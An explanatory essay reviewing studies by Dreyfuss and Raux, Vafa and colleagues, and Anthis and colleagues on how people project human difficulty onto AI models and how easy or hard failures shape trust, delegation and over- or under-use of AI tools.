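Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. People assume that what is hard for them is also hard for an AI system, or that texts they find similar are also similar to the system. People can do the same with each other. A native speaker's basic grammar mistake may be a sign of poor schooling, but the same mistake is weak evidence about the schooling of someone who learned the language as an adult.

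In their model, a person's estimate of how hard a question is for the AI is a weighted average:

$$\text{perceived difficulty} = \lambda \times \text{human difficulty} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{model difficulty}$$

The weight λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 1, a person assumes that the question is exactly as hard for the AI as it is for people. The formula describes someone who starts from human difficulty and adjusts it using a vague impression of what is hard for the AI. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ is. This can be a sensible way to reason with little information, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't take a position on whether projection is an error.

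### What people expected of ChatGPT

In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics test, ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its success rate was about the same however hard the problems were for people. To find out whether people expected this, the researchers asked online participants to solve ten of the problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. A separate group made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. Participants earned more if their estimates were accurate.

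| Estimated chance of success | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% | 80% |
| A random person | about 85% | about 30% | 64% |

The average estimate for ChatGPT was almost right, but participants expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

Their estimates fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates for a person fell almost as gently as those for ChatGPT. The difference may therefore come mainly from a belief that computers are better at mathematics, rather than from participants projecting human difficulty only in part.

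Next, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered estimates more than seeing it fail a hard one. Based on the published coefficients, the difference was about 5 percentage points between a problem that 9% of people missed and one that 77% missed. The difference between seeing it solve an easy problem and seeing it solve a hard one was larger, about 13 points.

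For this version of ChatGPT, neither difference was justified, and people erred more after seeing successes than after seeing failures. Seeing a model add 50-digit numbers may lead someone to overestimate it by more than seeing it miss 3913 + 92 would lead them to underestimate it.

Participants also gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of success in 43% of their first estimates. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may expect older kinds of automated aids to be perfect too, and they often underestimate the reliability of aids that make some errors.

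### Using the AI for everything or nothing

Projection can also affect which tasks people hand over. Suppose an AI is better than people at hard problems and worse at easy ones, so the best plan is to divide the work. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who projects fully will never settle on that plan, and will end up using the AI for everything or for nothing. If the AI beats people on hard problems, this person concludes that it has more ability and so must beat people on easy problems too.

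In the model, not using the AI at all is always a stable outcome, however good the AI is. A person who has given up on it no longer sees its answers, so they never find out that they misjudged it.

To test this, the researchers showed 117 participants 60 mathematics problems. For each one, participants chose either a random person or an AI to solve it, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, and the AI solved 66% of both. Finally, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

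About half of the participants saw an AI called Morgan, with a humanlike logo. The others saw the same system described as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% chose the best division of the work, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group.

The success rates show how much each final choice would cost.

| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
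|---|---|
| People for grade-school problems, AI for high-school problems | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for grade-school problems, people for high-school problems | 8.9 |

Using the AI for everything was the most common mistake in both groups, but it reduced the number of correct answers by only 1.2. Giving up on the AI would have reduced it by 4.3. The researchers chose the success rates to encourage overuse, so the experiment doesn't show which mistake is more common in ordinary life.

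The result comes from fewer than 60 people per group. The neutral description also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI, although the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this. In a larger earlier sample, 309 people also used the AI for everything less often when it was a black box, but they didn't choose the best division more often. Many of them apparently misjudged which problems were hard for people, so the researchers labelled the school levels in the second sample.

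Most participants in both of the later groups found the best division, so full projection doesn't describe how most people behaved after 60 rounds of feedback. Few users get feedback this clear. Someone who asks a model to summarize a contract, for example, isn't told right away whether the summary is correct.

### Mistakes that look absurd

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a ready-made answer that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

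The researchers showed 905 people, mostly current or expecting parents, three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. One group saw mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about the best brand of car seat with advice on where to install one. The other group saw less reasonable mistakes, such as answering that question with advice on baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

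The unreasonable mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, only about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and six in the second (1.3%) used Dewey.

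This experiment varied how absurd the mistakes looked, while the questions were equally difficult in both groups. It helps explain why a ridiculous answer can damage trust more than an ordinary wrong one, but it is not direct evidence about failures on easy questions.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the gap between them can't reflect a real difference in quality. The participants may still have reasoned well. An absurd answer is a reason to lower expectations if chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food are usually worse than chatbots that confuse car seats with their installation. The researchers studied only one chatbot, so they couldn't test this. They argue that Dewey always shows the answer its own matching score ranks highest, so how strange the match looks to a person is little evidence of the chatbot's quality. A parent who doesn't know how Dewey works can't take this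 into account.

### What depends on the age of the model

Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT running the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a model line from 2022. Its flat performance on school mathematics may not hold for later models, and the researchers say they don't mean it as a general claim. If a model were as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro was on the Korean entrance exam, people would probably underestimate its accuracy on hard problems but be nearly right about easy ones, and giving it every mathematics problem would be the best choice.

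The theory of all-or-nothing use applies to any AI that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The evidence about how people reason doesn't depend on how GPT-3.5 performed, since participants didn't know its pattern of mistakes. But the estimates come from December 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old, and people may reason differently now. Those who have since heard that chatbots can't count the r's in "strawberry" may be less surprised by failures on easy questions, or may expect them only in questions about letters.

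### How a better model can lead to worse results

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covers a wider range of topics. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

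For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore used a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and sampled those more heavily. After training on the judgments, BERT could compare a pair that changed people's estimates with one that didn't and correctly pick the one that did 81% of the time.

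BERT's predictions also suggest that failures change people's estimates more often than successes do. Over random pairs of questions, it predicted an average 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one example, a right answer to a basic colour question would probably not change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. The ability model predicts this pattern, though Vafa and colleagues warn that it doesn't hold for every pair.

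People did not change their estimates for most pairs of questions, so the user who saw the wrong sum might trust the contract summary as much as before, even if it includes a payment total.

Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how such inferences can make the better model a worse choice. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly decides to use the first model only for arithmetic, but after seeing the second succeed, assumes it can do all of mathematics. If the user has equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first model answers every question it is given correctly, while the second gets a third of them wrong.

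The second model still gives the user twice as many right answers. The user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer harms them more than a right answer helps them, so the researchers' results depend on how harmful mistakes are.

To score real models, they compared BERT's estimate *b* of how likely people thought a right answer was with whether the answer was right (*y* = 1) or wrong (*y* = 0):

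$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum \left[ yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b) \right]}{\sum \left[ y + \alpha(1-y) \right]}$$

The weight α sets how much wrong answers count. It is 1 for a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 99 for a user who needs to be 99% sure. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Score if users need to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
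| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the highest score of the eight models when mistakes do little harm and the lowest when they do great harm. This is probably because people see it give more right answers and become more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. People who see a weak model fail become more doubtful, and their doubt is more often justified.

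The reversal is small. In the last column, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 and Alpaca's 0.392 both mean that people gave the model a little over a 60% chance of answering correctly on questions it failed. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 probably failed relatively few of them, so chance could explain the gap.

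The score also covers all the sampled questions, including those a cautious user would never have given the model. It supports the claim that people didn't doubt GPT-4 more than weaker models on the questions it failed, but it doesn't show that they got worse results from GPT-4 on work they chose to give it.

### When people pay to use the tool

Anthis and colleagues tested whether easy failures affect what people are willing to pay. In a preregistered experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

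Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time, and doesn't mind the risk, should bid $0.25.

People bid less after seeing more failures. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The average bid did not differ significantly between easy failures ($0.23) and hard ones ($0.25, p = 0.161).

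This result is compatible with that of Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that an easy failure lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. With a $0.50 reward, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues measured a difference of about one cent before rounding, with a 95% interval from roughly minus one cent to plus four. Their experiment was large enough to reliably detect a difference of five cents, but could easily miss one of 2.5.

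An average over all the bids could also hide real changes. Participants bid on eight diagrams, from simple to complex. Someone who saw the tool fail only on simple diagrams might bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving the average about the same even though they had learned the tool's pattern.

Participants' stated expectations fell more after easy failures than after hard ones (p = 0.036 in a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.07). Participants rated survey statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the experiment. These statements are about AI in general, so the ratings don't show that people expected this tool to do worse.

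People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI may have reacted more strongly to easy failures. Among participants who saw five failures, this group bid significantly less when the failures were easy, while people who follow AI more closely did not. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of many groups, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

### Expected limits and clear limits

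Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing limits that match users' expectations from limits that are clear to users. This distinction also underlies their calculator example, and the table applies it to some of the cases above.

| | The user can tell where the limit is | The user can't tell where the limit is |
|---|---|---|
| The limit matches expectations | A calculator can't read a contract | A model gradually makes more mistakes as contracts get longer |
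| The limit is surprising | A tool fails every simple diagram and draws every complex one | A model adds 50-digit numbers but misses 3913 + 92 |

In the experiment, easy failures were surprising but easy to understand. Someone who saw the tool fail on the five simplest diagrams and succeed on the other five could use it for complex diagrams and draw the simple ones by hand. The researchers also ordered the examples by difficulty to make the pattern easier to notice. They suggest that easy and hard failures had similar effects on bids because the two patterns were about equally clear.

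Anthis and colleagues predict that hidden patterns of failure will reduce people's reliance on a tool more than surprising ones do. If they are right, the wrong sum should worry people more than a failed simple diagram, because it gives them no rule to follow. This is still a prediction, which they propose testing by making a tool fail only on diagrams with unusual characters in their labels.

Earlier research also supports the idea that easy failures hurt trust. Anthis and colleagues cite Papenmeier and colleagues (2022), who found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate if its mistakes were on tasks described as easy.

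In experiments on automated aids for spotting targets, people whose aid made mistakes on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones than people whose aid made mistakes only on difficult targets did. As a result, they performed worse overall. Unlike a user who can choose which diagrams to give an AI, they had to decide whether to believe the aid on each difficult target, where they needed it most.

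### When the inference is mistaken

When a model fails a question that looks easy, the question may be harder for models than it looks. Someone who assumes that models and people find the same questions hard will overlook this explanation. The effect of this oversight depends on how often easy-looking questions are hard for models.

The earlier user expected a model of unknown strength to solve half of the hard items. Suppose that some questions people find easy are as difficult for models as those items.

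| Share of easy-looking questions that are hard for models | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Expected success on hard items after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 23% |
| A fifth | 6.7 | 28% |
| Half | 4.8 | 30% |
| All | 4 | 32% |

A user who projects fully expects 23%. If half of the easy-looking questions are really hard for models, the right figure is 30%, so the user is 7 points too pessimistic. But even a user who understands this should lower their estimate by 20 points, to 30%. Most of the drop comes from not knowing whether the model is strong or weak, which makes an easy failure a good reason for doubt.

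The inference is more clearly mistaken when the user has already checked much of the model's work, such as 50 contract summaries, and found only one error.

Users can also generalize too far from a model's results. In the delegation experiment, a failure on a grade-school problem was useful evidence that people should do the grade-school problems themselves. Participants went wrong only if they used that failure to judge the model on high-school problems, or if they delegated grade-school problems because the model had succeeded on high-school ones.

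Judging a language model as if it were a person can lead a user to the right conclusion for the wrong reason. A user who sees a model fail at addition might distrust its summary of a contract, because a person who can't add shouldn't be reading contracts. That argument is a bad one for language models, but the user is still right to check any payment total in the summary.

### Over-use and under-use

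People often start to over-use a model after seeing it succeed at a hard task. A user who has seen one solve an olympiad problem may accept its total for a payment schedule without checking. If the model gets 1% of such totals wrong, at the costs assumed earlier, each unchecked total costs the user ten times as much on average as a check. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers, so users may not notice these mistakes in time.

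Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. Hard tasks may make this worse. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how difficulty may lead people to rely on an automated aid more, because they find the task hard themselves, or less, because they notice the aid making more mistakes. A user who can't follow the contract is unlikely to notice the mistakes, and so will probably rely on the aid more.

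Under-use often begins when a model fails an easy question. If a model's contract summaries save a user two hours each, a user who gives up on them because of one wrong sum loses two hours per contract. Sometimes giving up is right. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may do worse with an automated aid than without one if it is right less than about 70–75% of the time. But one easy failure isn't enough to show that a model's summaries are below that level.

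A user who relies on a model too much will eventually run into some of its mistakes, though perhaps after they have done harm, but a user who has stopped using it won't be corrected this way and may go on judging new models by an old one's mistake. In Dreyfuss and Raux's extension of their theory to an AI that improves over time, people who project human difficulty onto the AI start using it too late, and then also give it the tasks that people still do better.
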